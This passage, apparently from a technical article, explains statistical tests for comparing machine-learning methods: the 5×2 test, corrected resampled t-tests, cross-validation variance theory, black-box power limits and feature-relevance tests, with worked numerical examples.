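| Ten-fold cross-validated t-test | 10 | Acceptable in simulations, consistently raised with real programs | Highest |
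| 5×2 test | 10 | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar's test |

The cross-validated t-test appears more powerful partly because its standard error is too small, which makes it reject more often whether or not the null hypothesis is true. A fair comparison of power would first adjust the tests to the same false positive rate.

Dietterich recommended McNemar's test when a researcher can run each algorithm only once, and the 5×2 test when ten runs are feasible. The 5×2 test also measures how much the result depends on the training set. McNemar's test ignores that variation, so its low type I error in these experiments doesn't hold for every comparison of training methods.

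For example, suppose the two methods' classifiers disagree on 30 per cent of photographs, and the true gap between them varies across training sets with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single-split test without a continuity correction then has a false positive rate of about 5.4 per cent with 100 test photographs and about 35 per cent with 10,000. The rate is lower with the smaller test set because noise from the test photographs is much larger than the variation between training sets.

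In Nadeau and Bengio's experiment on letter recognition, a single-split t-test closely related to McNemar's test rejected true null hypotheses at a rate above its nominal level. One possible reason this result differs from Dietterich's is that he used McNemar's test with the continuity correction, which makes it less likely to reject.

### How the 5×2 test works

The 5×2 test splits the data into two random halves. It trains both methods on the first half and tests them on the second, then swaps the halves. This gives two mean differences. Repeating the procedure with four more random splits brings the total to ten.

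Within each halving, half the squared gap between the two differences estimates the variance of a single difference. The test averages the five estimates and divides the first of the ten differences by the square root of that average. It compares the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a two-sided 5 per cent cut-off of 2.57.

Suppose method B leads by 3.0 and 1.0 points in the first halving, and the two differences within each of the five halvings are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 3 points apart. The average variance estimate is (4 + 9 + 1 + 16 + 9)/10 = 3.9, and its square root is 1.97. The statistic is 3.0/1.97 = 1.52, so the test doesn't reject.

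According to lecture notes from the University of Auckland, two folds are used because both test sets are then large and the two training sets share no examples. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their examples. The notes report that five repetitions gave the lowest type I error, although Nadeau and Bengio consider the number arbitrary.

The test computes ten differences but puts only one in the numerator, because the ten come from the same data and nobody knows how much averaging them would reduce the variance. The denominator estimates the variance of a single difference. The remaining error comes from the correlation r between the two differences in one halving, which makes the variance estimate too small by a factor of 1/(1 − r). This factor doesn't depend on the number of repetitions, so extra halvings cannot increase it. If r is 0.1, the false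 positive rate rises only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

A smaller flaw, which Nadeau and Bengio point out, is that the first difference appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio doesn't exactly follow the t distribution even under ideal conditions. An analyst can correct this by leaving the first halving out of the denominator, which reduces the degrees of freedom to four, or by using √2 times the average of the first two differences as the numerator, which keeps five. The second correction also removes the arbitrary choice of which of the first two halves comes first. In the example above, swapping them would have changed the original statistic from 1.52 to 0.51.

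Using only one difference reduces the test's power. In the letter-recognition experiments, the correlation between results from different half-and-half splits was about 0.18 for two evenly matched methods. By the lemma, averaging 15 such splits would cut the standard deviation of the estimate by about half.

Training on half the data can also change the result of the comparison. In the same experiments, each data set had 300 letters. With 150 training examples, one version of the nearest-neighbour method tied with a decision tree, at about 69 per cent errors each. With 270, the tree's error rate was about 3 points lower. A valid 5×2 test would find no difference between these methods, although the researcher might be planning to train on nearly all 300 letters.

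### The corrected resampled t-test

By the lemma, multiplying S² by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), instead of by 1/J, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the average. But the analyst doesn't know ρ and can't estimate it from the results of the splits, because the shared part cancels out of every difference between them.

Nadeau and Bengio therefore approximate ρ by supposing that the loss difference on a photograph doesn't depend on which training set the methods used. Each photograph then has one fixed loss difference, and every split simply averages these numbers over a different test set. With n photographs, n_test of them in each test set, and a variance of σ² for a single loss difference, the calculation goes as follows:

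- The variance of one split's mean difference is σ²/n_test.
- Two random test sets share n_test²/n photographs on average, and each shared photograph adds σ²/n_test² to the covariance. The covariance is therefore σ²/n.
- Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ = n_test/n.

For 100 test photographs out of 300, this gives the value of 1/3 used above. The ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n_test/n_train, where n_train is the number of training photographs, so the corrected statistic is

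t = (average difference) / (S × √(1/J + n_test/n_train))

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the 30 splits favour B by an average of 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The uncorrected standard error is 3.0/√30 = 0.55, which gives a t-value of 3.65 and a p-value of 0.001. The corrected standard error is 3.0 × √(1/30 + 1/2) = 2.19, so t is 0.91 and p is 0.37. However many splits the laboratory adds, the term n_test/n_train remains, and with these figures the standard error cannot fall below 2.12.

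Nadeau and Bengio call their approximation "gross", but prefer it to the resampled t-test's assumption that ρ is zero. They expect the approximation to work best when the trained model changes little from one training set to another, as with a simple model and plenty of data. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods can change a great deal. This instability can lower the correlation ρ, because an unlucky training set affects only its own split, or raise it, because overlapping training sets produce similar models.

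They estimated the actual correlation in 14 simulations, covering regression, classification of points from two bell-shaped clouds, and letter recognition. With 90 per cent of the data used for training, the formula assumes a correlation of 0.10. The estimates for differences between two methods ranged from about 0.06 to just over 0.10. With 15 splits, a correlation of 0.06 would make the corrected test too strict, giving a false positive rate between 2 and 3 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

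The correction is riskier when testing a single method's error rate. For a tree in one simulation, the correlation was about 0.17, which would raise the false positive rate of such a test to about 10 per cent. Subtracting one method's losses from the other's apparently cancels much of the correlation.

### Testing the corrections

Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 data sets of 300 letters each from a collection of 20,000 for the letter-recognition test in the shorter conference version of their paper. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour method, whose distance measure they distorted to lower its accuracy to the tree's. They tested many hypothetical values for the gap between the two methods at a nominal level of 10 per cent. The rejection rate at the true gap is the false positive rate, and the rates at other values give an idea of the power.

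For a fair comparison, every procedure used 150 training examples, the most the 5×2 test can use. One version of the corrected test used 30 of the remaining letters for testing and discarded the other 120, to keep the training set five times as large as the test set.

The uncorrected resampled t-test had what they called a "ridiculously high" false positive rate. The rates for the corrected test and the 5×2 test were not significantly above 10 per cent, or only barely. With 500 data sets, a measured rate has to exceed about 12 per cent to be significantly above 10, so the experiment could have missed a small excess. The corrected test had more power than the 5×2 test because it averaged 15 splits, even when it discarded 40 per cent of the data.

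When 90 per cent of the data went to training, which is more common, the corrected test's false positive rate was usually close to the nominal level or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

These experiments from the 1990s used small data sets and simple programs, so the measured error rates may not apply to large neural networks. The lemma holds for any learning method, but the approximation of ρ has to be checked for each kind of method.

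Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious test, the conservative Z, which avoids guessing ρ. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves with no examples in common.
2. Run the whole procedure of J splits separately within each half, which gives two independent average differences.
3. Take half the squared gap between them as an estimate of the variance.
4. Repeat with M new random halvings, average the M variance estimates, and use the result to test the average difference from the full data set.

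With 300 photographs and test sets of 30, each half leaves 120 for training, while the full data set leaves 270. The procedure therefore estimates the variance for smaller training sets. Nadeau and Bengio conjecture, with an argument but no proof, that the variance usually falls as the training set grows, because the trained models become more stable. If so, the estimate is too large on average, and the test tends to give too few false positives.

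The conservative Z had about the same power as the corrected t-test in its usual setting. But with J = 15 and M = 10, it needs 300 more training runs per method than the corrected t-test. In the experiments, M between 5 and 10 was enough.

### Why cross-validation is harder to correct

The argument for the correction relies on test sets that overlap by chance, but in k-fold cross-validation the test folds never overlap. If the loss difference on an example didn't depend on the training set, the fold results would be independent and the ordinary t-test would need no correction.

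Results from different folds are correlated because any two training sets share most of their examples, and each test fold is part of the training set for every other fold. With ten folds, even a correlation of 0.05 raises the false positive rate of a nominal 5 per cent test to 10 per cent.

An analyst can still put J = k and n_test/n_train = 1/(k − 1) into the corrected formula. With ten folds, this multiplies the standard error by 1.45, which would be the right correction if the correlation between folds, ρ, were 0.1. If ρ were zero, the test's false positive rate would be only about 1 per cent. The formula is therefore a rule of thumb for cross-validation, and the overlap calculation gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to any other value of ρ.

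Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can solve this problem completely, because the variance of a k-fold cross-validation estimate has no unbiased estimator, whatever the number of folds. An unbiased estimator would have to be right on average for every possible distribution of the data. *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) summarises the theorem.

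The reason is easiest to see with 300 photographs in ten folds of 30. Let μ be the true average gap between the methods, σ² the variance of one loss difference, ω the covariance between two loss differences in the same fold, and γ the covariance between two in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation average is

σ²/300 + 29ω/300 + 270γ/300

An estimator has to combine the averages of three quantities that the analyst can compute: the squared loss difference, the product of two loss differences in the same fold, and the product of two in different folds. The averages have expected values σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ². To get the right amounts of σ², ω and γ, their weights must be 1/300, 29/300 and 270/300, which add up to one. To remove μ², the weights must add up to zero, so no choice of weights meets both requirements.

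The combination with the first set of weights equals the square of the cross-validation average. If the methods are equally good, μ is zero and this combination is an unbiased estimate of the variance. But it is useless for a test, because dividing the average by the square root of its square always gives 1 or −1.

The theorem arises because there is only one data set. If the photographs in it happen to give B an extra point in every fold, the results look the same as if B were truly one point better. Nadeau and Bengio had similarly proved that, for repeated random splits, no non-negative estimator based on the recorded losses is unbiased in general. Both results allow estimators whose bias disappears as the data set grows, and central limit theorems for cross-validation use such estimators under conditions on how stable the training methods are.

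### Smaller training sets and U-statistics

Fuchs and colleagues get around the theorem by changing the number of training examples and using every possible split. They train both methods on g examples, test them on one other example, and average the loss difference over every choice of the g + 1 examples. An average over all subsets of a given size is called a U-statistic. This one has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator of the gap between the methods at training size g.

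The expected value of this average's square is its variance plus μ², so isolating the variance requires an unbiased estimate of μ², which cross-validation couldn't provide. If two groups of g + 1 examples have no examples in common, their results are independent, and the product of those results has expected value μ². Averaging these products over all pairs of such groups and subtracting the result from the squared average gives an unbiased estimate of the variance.

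This requires enough data for two separate groups, so n must be at least 2g + 2. With 300 photographs, g can be at most 149. Two-fold cross-validation trains on 150, just over the limit, and ten-fold cross-validation trains on 270. A researcher who wants the unbiased variance estimate therefore has to compare the methods after training them on less than half of the data. This can miss a difference that appears with more training data, as in the letter-recognition example, where the method that was better at 270 examples only tied at 150.

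Fuchs and colleagues prove that dividing the average by the resulting standard error gives an asymptotically exact test, meaning that its false positive rate approaches the nominal level as the data set grows and g stays fixed. The proof therefore offers little assurance for 300 photographs with g = 149, where the data contain only two separate groups. It also assumes that the training methods are deterministic and ignore the order of the examples, that the losses are bounded, and that the variance doesn't vanish in a degenerate way.

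Computing the full average is impossible in practice, since there are roughly 10⁸⁹ ways to choose 149 photographs from 300. Fuchs and colleagues instead approximate it with a random selection of splits and derive how many are needed for a given precision. Extra splits only bring the calculation closer to the full average, and don't shrink the standard error towards zero as they do in the resampled t-test. Fuchs and colleagues used the test on gene-expression data to compare two settings of the lasso, a regression method that drops less useful variables, and it did not reject the hypothesis that the two settings had equal error rates.

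## Can a test say which training method is better, not only which trained model?

A test can support a claim about training methods only if it accounts for how much the result would vary if both methods were run again. One training run per method gives no information about this variation. Researchers with plenty of data can repeat the training on fresh examples. Those with only one small data set have to rely on cross-validation, and the available theorems about it either assume that the methods are stable or apply only to the models already trained.

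### One training run per method

Suppose each method trains once. The two classifiers have a true risk gap G, which is A's risk minus B's, and another training run would give a different G. Its average over training runs, Δ, is the gap between the methods, and its variance is τ². On n test photographs, the mean loss difference D̄ varies around G with variance σ²/n. Its total variance around Δ is therefore

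Var(D̄) = σ²/n + τ²

with σ² averaged over training runs. The two parts correspond to Eve and colleagues' evaluation noise and training instability. More photographs shrink only σ²/n, which is also the only part that a paired test estimates. A single run gives no way to estimate τ².

For example, suppose the laboratory tests its two classifiers on 10,000 photographs and finds 800 discordant ones. A alone errs on 440 and B alone on 360, so B leads by 0.8 points, with z = 2.83 and p = 0.005. The laboratory then uses both methods to train new classifiers on new photographs with new seeds. This time A alone errs on 365 and B alone on 435, so A leads by 0.7 points, with z = −2.47 and p = 0.013. Both results can be correct about the trained models, because the first B may be better than the first A, and the second A better than the second B.

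In three more pairs, B leads by 1.1, −0.4 and 0.2 points. Over the five pairs, B's average lead is 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.76, so the standard error is 0.34. A t-test on the five leads gives t = 0.58 and p = 0.59, which is no evidence that either method is better.

If τ is one point, it accounts for 93 per cent of the variance of a single comparison. Doubling the test set would reduce the variance by only 4 per cent, while training two pairs instead of one would nearly halve it. If method B were better by half a point on average, method A would still produce the better classifier in about 31 per cent of pairs.

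The t-test on the gaps has its own weakness if the laboratory tests every pair on the same photographs. With K pairs, the variance of the average gap is

σ_a²/n + (τ² + σ_e²/n)/K

where σ_a² is the variance, across photographs, of the loss difference averaged over all possible training runs, and σ_e² is the rest of σ². The spread between pairs doesn't reflect σ_a²/n, because an unrepresentative test set shifts all the gaps together. Suppose σ_a² is half of σ². The omitted term is then 16 per cent of the variance with five pairs but 79 per cent with 100, and the nominal 5 per cent test on 100 pairs has a false positive rate of about 37 per cent. The laboratory can use new test photographs for every pair. Alternatively, it can average each photograph's loss difference over the pairs, calculate the usual standard error across photographs, and add its square to the squared standard error across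 pairs. The sum is slightly too large, so this is a cautious choice.

Retraining with new seeds on the same training photographs measures only part of τ². The results support a claim about how the methods perform on average with that one training set.

The size of τ depends on the methods and the data. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues found that the sampling of data, the initial weights and the choice of settings all markedly affected results across five deep-learning tasks. Randomising more of these sources brought a low-compute estimate closer to the ideal one, which needed 51 times as much computing. There is less evidence for recent language models, since every repetition means training another large model. Wang's mixed results for models that differed only in their seeds suggest that a value of τ from one benchmark may not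 apply to another.

### Two targets for cross-validation

With only 300 photographs, the laboratory cannot give each pair its own data. It can use ten-fold cross-validation, but there is no unbiased estimate of the variance of the resulting average. A simple estimate of that variance may still become accurate as the data set grows, depending on what the average is supposed to measure.

The *k-fold gap* is the average true risk gap of the k pairs that the laboratory trained. It depends on the data set and can only be estimated, because each pair is tested on a small fold. The *expected gap* is the average of the k-fold gap over all the data sets the laboratory might have collected. The training-method claim is about the expected gap, which equals Δ at the training size used in the folds.

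Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove a central limit theorem for the k-fold gap. Write h(z, T) for the loss difference on example z when both methods train on the set T. If R̂ is the cross-validation average over n examples and R is the k-fold gap, then under the conditions below

√n(R̂ − R)/σ_n

approaches a standard normal distribution. Here σ_n² is the variance across examples of h̄(z), the loss difference on z averaged over training sets.

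The overlap between training sets matters less here because a training set that favours B raises both R̂ and R, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared shift. Each held-out example then contributes its loss difference minus the risk gap of the pair of models that produced it. If this remainder hardly depends on the training set, the n remainders behave like n independent draws.

### Loss stability

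The theorem's main condition limits how much the remainder can change when one training example changes. Let T′ be the training set T with one example replaced by an independent draw, and write R(T) for the true risk gap after training on T. The loss stability is

γ = E[((h(z, T) − h(z, T′)) − (R(T) − R(T′)))²]

averaged over which example is replaced. It must shrink faster than σ_n²/n. Replacing one training photograph may make B's classifier slightly worse everywhere, because subtracting R(T) − R(T′) removes a uniform change. It must not do much to change which photographs favour A and which favour B.

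Bayle and colleagues show that the departure from independent draws has a variance of at most 1.5n(1 − 1/k)γ, when scaled so that the main term has variance σ_n². For some methods, including those that minimise certain smooth, strongly curved losses, γ is of order 1/n², so this bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

The condition is hard to meet with right-or-wrong scores. Suppose there are 10,000 photographs in ten folds, σ_n² is 0.08, and replacing one training photograph changes the loss difference by 1 on one new photograph in 10,000. The bound is then 1.35, which is too far above 0.08 to guarantee anything. Even a simple classifier can fail the condition. If one training example moves its boundary by order 1/n, the share of photographs whose classification changes is also of order 1/n, which shrinks slightly too slowly to meet the condition.

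A second version of the theorem helps when the number of folds stays fixed, as in ten-fold cross-validation. It requires only that the pattern of loss differences across examples stabilizes relative to σ_n, at any speed, as the training set grows. A classifier whose boundary converges can satisfy this, provided σ_n doesn't also shrink.

To estimate the variance, the analyst pools all n held-out loss differences and calculates their ordinary variance around the overall mean. Another version calculates the variance within each fold and averages the results. Both versions apply the paired z-test from earlier sections to all the held-out differences at once. The cross-validated t-test that Dietterich studied uses the average difference from each of the k folds instead.

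### How the test performed

Bayle and colleagues tried the procedure on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with 500 data sets at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000 examples. They compared random forests, small neural networks and penalised linear models, using ten-fold cross-validation. In the main comparisons, their test had more power than the single-split test, the 5×2 test, the cross-validated t-test and both versions of the resampled t-test. Every test rejected true null hypotheses less than 5 per cent of the time.

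Those low rates are weak evidence that the tests are valid. The tests were one-sided, and the researchers measured false positives in the direction where the null hypothesis usually held, often by a comfortable margin. Even the uncorrected resampled t-test passed. The researchers also judged each test against the average risk of the models trained for that test, so the results don't show that any of the tests controls false positives for the claim that one training method is better than another.

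They had also chosen very stable settings, such as trees with a single split and heavily penalised networks. With deeper trees and a weaker penalty, the false positive rate of every test except the single-split one rose above 5 per cent. Confidence intervals for the risk of one method at a time were still good, even with these unstable methods. Loss differences between two methods vary less than the losses themselves, so σ_n is smaller and the same amount of instability matters more. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, also warns that normal intervals can be too narrow when comparing two models.

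### The extra variance for the expected gap

In *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, Austern and Zhou (2020) reach a result similar to that of Bayle and colleagues for the k-fold gap, but under stricter conditions. They also study the expected gap, for which they find that the variance has two additional parts.

These come from the two roles that each photograph plays. When the laboratory tests on photograph i, the photograph contributes a_i, the amount by which its average loss difference departs from the overall mean. When the laboratory trains on it, the photograph shifts the risk gap of the trained pairs by about b_i divided by the size of the training set. Adding up these effects gives, to a first approximation,

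R̂ − Δ = (1/n) × Σ(a_i + b_i)

and therefore

Var(R̂) = (Var(a) + Var(b) + 2Cov(a, b))/n

The ordinary test uses only Var(a). If Var(b) is equally large and the covariance is zero, the test uses half the true variance, which gives the 17 per cent false positive rate calculated earlier. A larger data set doesn't lower this rate, because all the parts of the variance shrink at the same rate.

Sometimes b is negligible, such as when a method has a fixed number of parameters and minimises the same smooth loss that the test uses. Its parameters end up near the bottom of the risk curve, where the curve is flat, so small changes in them hardly affect the risk. The k-fold gap and the expected gap are then nearly equal, and the ordinary test works for both in large samples.

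Common practices break this match between training and testing. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty during training that the test loss leaves out, and researchers train most classifiers on a smooth loss but test them by counting errors. Austern and Zhou measure the effect by comparing two-fold cross-validation with a single half-and-half split. If the two folds were independent, cross-validation would halve the variance. In their ridge example, it divides the variance by 3.4. For linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier, it does so by 1.6 on one kind of data and by 2.4 on another. The covariance between the folds can therefore be positive or negative, and an analyst cannot correct for it with one fixed factor.

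Austern and Zhou's variance estimate measures the effect directly. It runs cross-validation on half of the data, replaces one example at a time with an example from the other half, and records how much the result changes. With 300 photographs and ten folds, this takes about 1,360 training runs per method. Ridge regression has a formula that avoids the retraining. For ridge regression, the nominal 95 per cent intervals for a single method's risk contained the true risk 93 per cent of the time with 20 examples and 95 to 96 per cent with 800. Austern and Zhou describe the estimate as computationally intractable for methods in general when samples are large.

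The training part of the variance stays under control only if replacing one example changes the risk by no more than about 1/n. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) notes that this looks much stricter than the condition on individual losses, but argues that risk is often far more stable than the loss on any one example.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, use the two roles an example can play, training and testing, to derive an exact variance formula for any sample size. They show that, for a given training size, k-fold cross-validation has the smallest variance to a first approximation, because it uses every example equally often in each role. Repeated random splits test on some examples more often than others, which adds noise. The formula includes variation from new data and new splits but not from new seeds,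 which they hold fixed or average out. Bayle and colleagues also treat the seeds as given, so a researcher working with neural networks has to measure variation between seeds separately.

### Nested cross-validation

The ordinary standard error can be far too small when there are few examples and many features. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a penalised logistic regression. The ordinary 90 per cent interval for the error rate missed its target 31 per cent of the time, because the variance was underestimated by a factor of 2.65. With the same underestimate, a nominal 5 per cent test would have a false positive rate of 23 per cent.

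Its formula is essentially the one that Bayle and colleagues prove valid for the average risk of the k trained models. The two results are compatible because they concern different targets and because the proof applies only to large samples and stable methods. Bates and colleagues point out that methods may not be stable on small or high-dimensional data sets like theirs.

They also consider a third target, the risk of the final model that a researcher trains on all the data. For ordinary linear regression with normal noise, they prove that the cross-validation estimate is independent of this model's true error, given the input features. A researcher could estimate that error just as well by cross-validating on a different data set with the same inputs and new outcomes. Cross-validation therefore cannot show whether this particular training set produced a better model than usual. In simulations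 with logistic regression, the correlation between the estimate and the true error was small but not zero.

To get a better standard error, Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which checks cross-validation estimates against data they didn't use:

1. Divide the data into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Run cross-validation on the other nine folds to get an inner estimate of the risk.
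3. Train a model on all nine folds and calculate its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the inner estimate and this average.
5. Subtract the noise in the average, which is the variance of the losses in that fold divided by their number.
6. Repeat for every fold and many random divisions, and average the results.

Step 5 works because the fold set aside is independent of the other nine. The mean squared difference in step 4 is therefore the inner estimate's mean squared error plus the noise from the fold. Subtracting the noise leaves an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error. Bates and colleagues then rescale the result for the full sample size and correct the risk estimate for bias.

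The next table shows roughly how often nominal 90 per cent intervals missed the expected risk of one method. The ideal rate is 10 per cent. The last column compares the widths of the nested and ordinary intervals.

| Simulation | Ordinary | Nested | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100 examples, 20 features, harder problem | 17% | 7% | 1.23 |
| Logistic, 100 examples, 20 features, easier problem | 12% | 5% | 1.47 |
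| Penalised logistic, 90 examples, 1,000 features | 30% | 14% | 1.53 |
| Penalised logistic, 200 examples, 1,000 features | 22% | 10% | 1.66 |
| Penalised linear, 100 examples, 500 features | 30% | 8% | 1.89 |

The nested intervals do much better, although their theory concerns the risk of the final model. Bates and colleagues did not know how to derive a similar estimate for the expected risk, so the good coverage in the table is an empirical finding. The subtraction argument also works for loss differences, but the simulations tested only one method at a time. Experiments by Bayle and colleagues suggest that comparisons are more sensitive to instability.

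Each division into ten folds takes 100 training runs, and Bates and colleagues used 200 divisions, or 20,000 runs per method. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) speeds up the calculation for one family of methods. For a method that takes hours to train, the corrected resampled t-test is much more practical, though it relies on a rough guess at the correlation.

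### What no test can guarantee

All these procedures depend on assumptions about the training methods. Luo and Barber prove that such assumptions are unavoidable unless the available data are many times larger than one training set. They consider "black-box" tests, which can run the two training programs any number of times, on real or invented data, but cannot inspect the code. Such a test must keep its false positive rate at or below α for every possible pair of methods and every population.

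Suppose the laboratory has N photographs and wants to compare the methods at training size n. A thought experiment gives the main part of the limit:

1. Method B is truly better by Δ on average, and the largest possible gap is Δ_max.
2. Add a rare kind of photograph to the population, with probability c per draw. Change the programs so that a single rare photograph in the training set makes B worse than A by Δ_max.
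3. Choose c so that the average gap is exactly zero. This requires a training set of n photographs to contain no rare ones with probability Δ_max/(Δ + Δ_max).
4. The null hypothesis is now true, so the test may reject at most a fraction α of the time. But all N photographs are ordinary with probability (1 + Δ/Δ_max) to the power −N/n, and the test then cannot distinguish this case from the original one.

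The power in the original case, multiplied by the probability in step 4, can therefore be at most α. Rearranging gives

power ≤ α × (1 + Δ/Δ_max)^(N/n)

The full theorem adds a small correction that matters when N is small. With 300 photographs, training sets of 200 and a 5 per cent level, the power is at most 16 per cent even if A is always wrong and B is always right. For a true gap of two points, the power is below 6 per cent. Detecting that gap with 80 per cent power would require at least 27,000 photographs, about 135 times the size of the training set. For losses without an upper limit, no amount of data gives such a test useful power.

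Resampling cannot overcome this limit. Luo and Barber show that a simple test is nearly optimal for the related problem of deciding whether one method's error rate is below a threshold. The test divides the data into separate batches, trains once on each batch, tests each model on a single new example and counts the errors. They say that a similar test works for some comparisons between methods.

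Comparing two methods is a special case of evaluating one. A researcher can treat methods A and B as a single method that returns a pair of predictions, and define its loss as a constant plus B's loss minus A's loss. B beats A exactly when the combined method's risk is below the constant. Pairing can still cancel noise, but it doesn't remove the limit on evaluating a single method.

The rare photograph in the thought experiment is contrived, and few real training methods would become much less accurate because of one training example. The theorem therefore doesn't show that nested cross-validation or the 5×2 test fails on ordinary problems, but it does mean that confidence in these tests has to come from knowledge of the training methods or from simulations with similar methods.

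Luo and Barber find that assuming a training method is moderately stable doesn't remove the limit on power. They measure stability by the average change in the loss on a new example when one training example is removed. For losses between 0 and 1, the same limit applies if the test has to allow for average changes as large as 2/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 200 training photographs, that means a change in the result on one new photograph in 100.

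If the average change shrinks faster than 1/n, each trained model's risk approaches the method's expected risk. The claims about the trained models and the training methods then converge, and a large enough held-out set can test both. Cecil and Mentch cite the need for such strong stability when explaining why they use the risk of the trained models. But convergence alone doesn't make the ordinary test valid. If the laboratory enlarges its training and test sets together, and the variation between training runs shrinks only as fast as the noise from the test photographs, the false positive rate for the training-method claim stays too high at every sample size.

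## Why do tests fail when both methods approach the same best predictor?

The best rule in each class is unknown, so a test of the best-predictor claim has to use trained models instead. In the degenerate case, both classes share the same best rule, so the two trained models become more alike as the training set grows, and the spread of their loss differences shrinks towards zero. The standard error can then become as small as the errors left in the models after training. The test may reject only because one model is less well trained, and it can keep doing so however much data the researcher collects.

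### Predicting a mean

Suppose the outcome Y has a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and there are no features to predict it from. Model A always predicts 0. Model B predicts b, the average of n training outcomes. The best constant prediction is 0, so A has already found it and B gets closer to it as n grows. Under squared loss, the loss difference on test outcome Y_i is

D_i = Y_i² − (Y_i − b)² = 2bY_i − b²

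For a given b, this has mean −b² and standard deviation 2|b|. A therefore has the lower risk unless b happens to be exactly 0. With m test outcomes whose average is Ȳ, the studentised statistic is approximately

z = √m(2bȲ − b²)/(2|b|) = ±√mȲ − √m|b|/2

where the sign is that of b. The first term follows the standard normal distribution. In the second, b behaves like Z/√n, where Z is a standard normal draw, so B's excess risk shifts the statistic towards A by √(m/n)|Z|/2.

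For example, with 100 training outcomes b might be 0.1, which makes the true risk gap 0.01 in A's favour. With 100 test outcomes, the standard error is 0.2/10 = 0.02, so the gap is half a standard error. With 1,600 test outcomes, the gap is two standard errors. If the laboratory instead increases both the training and test sets from 100 to 10,000 outcomes, b is typically about 0.01, so the gap is 0.0001 and the standard error is 0.0002, which still makes the gap half a standard error.

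The next table shows how often one-sided 5 per cent tests reject in each direction.

| Test outcomes (m) | Test favours A | Test favours B |
|---|---|---|
| n/100 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| n/10 | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| n | 12% | 2.5% |
| 16n | 45% | 0.8% |
| 100n | 74% | 0.3% |

Every rejection in A's favour is correct about the two trained models, because A has the lower risk. Someone choosing between these two models can use the test unchanged. But a researcher who concludes from a rejection that no constant predicts as well as 0 has a false positive, because 0 is itself a constant.

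The test fails because it measures the gap between the trained models instead of the gap between the best rules. It is accurate for the gap it measures because the normal approximation holds. The standardised loss difference is Y_i with a plus or minus sign, which easily meets the uniform integrability condition.

In this example, a test for B's advantage rejects too rarely. The same happens when a researcher uses linear regression to test whether k extra features help and those features are useless. The shift against the larger model is then roughly √(mk/n)/2. With 25 useless features and m = n, the test almost never favours the larger model and favours the smaller one about 78 per cent of the time. False positives for the larger model appear when the smaller model has more training error left, which can happen with penalised regression or neural networks.

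### Leftover training error

Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, study this problem for tests of whether a group of features, such as a region of an X-ray, helps to predict an outcome. They train a full model on all the features and a reduced model on data in which a constant replaces the features in question. Let A be the reduced model and B the full one. Write G for the risk gap between the trained models, Δ* for the gap between the best rules, and e_A and e_B for the excess risks. If s is the standard deviation of the loss differences, the statistic splits into three terms:

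z = √m(D̄ − G)/s + √m(e_A − e_B)/s + √mΔ*/s

The first term is noise from the test set, the second is leftover training error, and the third is the signal the researcher wants to detect. If the features are useless, Δ* is zero and the third term disappears. The test is then valid only if the second term disappears too.

When the best rules differ, s approaches a positive value, so the second term vanishes if the excess risks shrink faster than 1/√m. When they are the same, s shrinks too. In the mean example, the excess risk falls like 1/n and s falls like 1/√n, so the second term is of order √(m/n). If s falls as fast as the excess risks, the second term grows like √m, so a larger test set makes the test worse.

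### Adding noise or dividing the test set

Dai and colleagues' one-split test keeps s from vanishing by adding random noise. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into n training examples and m test examples.
2. Train the full and reduced models on the training examples.
3. Add ρ times a fresh standard normal draw to each loss difference on the test examples.
4. Divide the new mean by its standard error and compare the result with the normal curve.

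The noise has mean zero, so it doesn't favour either model, and it keeps the standard deviation from falling below about ρ. If the difference in excess risk shrinks like n^(−γ), the second term is now at most of order √m × n^(−γ). It tends to zero if m grows more slowly than n^(2γ). In the mean example γ is 1, so the training and test sets can be the same size. For a slow learner with γ = 1/4, the test set has to grow more slowly than the square root of the training set's size.

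This condition concerns growth rates, so an analyst can't use it to decide whether 1,000 test examples are too many for a particular network. Dai and colleagues offer a cautious rule that satisfies the condition for every positive γ. One version of the rule uses 1,000 of 2,000 examples for testing, but only 1,664 of 100,000. Most of the extra data goes to training, and the standard error barely improves.

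The two-split test needs no added noise. It divides the test examples into two halves and measures the full model's loss on one half and the reduced model's on the other. The two averages are independent, so the variance of their difference stays positive even if the models are identical. The condition on m and n still applies.

Dai and colleagues simulated a neural network with three useless features and ran the tests at a nominal level of 5 per cent. Without noise, the one-split test's false positive rate was 8.3 per cent with 2,000 examples, 10.9 per cent with 6,000 and 19.3 per cent with 10,000. With noise of size ρ = 1, its rates were between 5.3 and 6.1 per cent. The two-split test's rates were between 4.7 and 5.1 per cent.

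Neither method helps if the trained model never approaches the best rule. In another of their simulations, the network was half as wide as the one that generated the data. The one-split test's false positive rate was 6.7 per cent, and it rose to 14 per cent when they combined p-values from five random splits. With a network of the right width, the two rates were 2.5 and 3.0 per cent.

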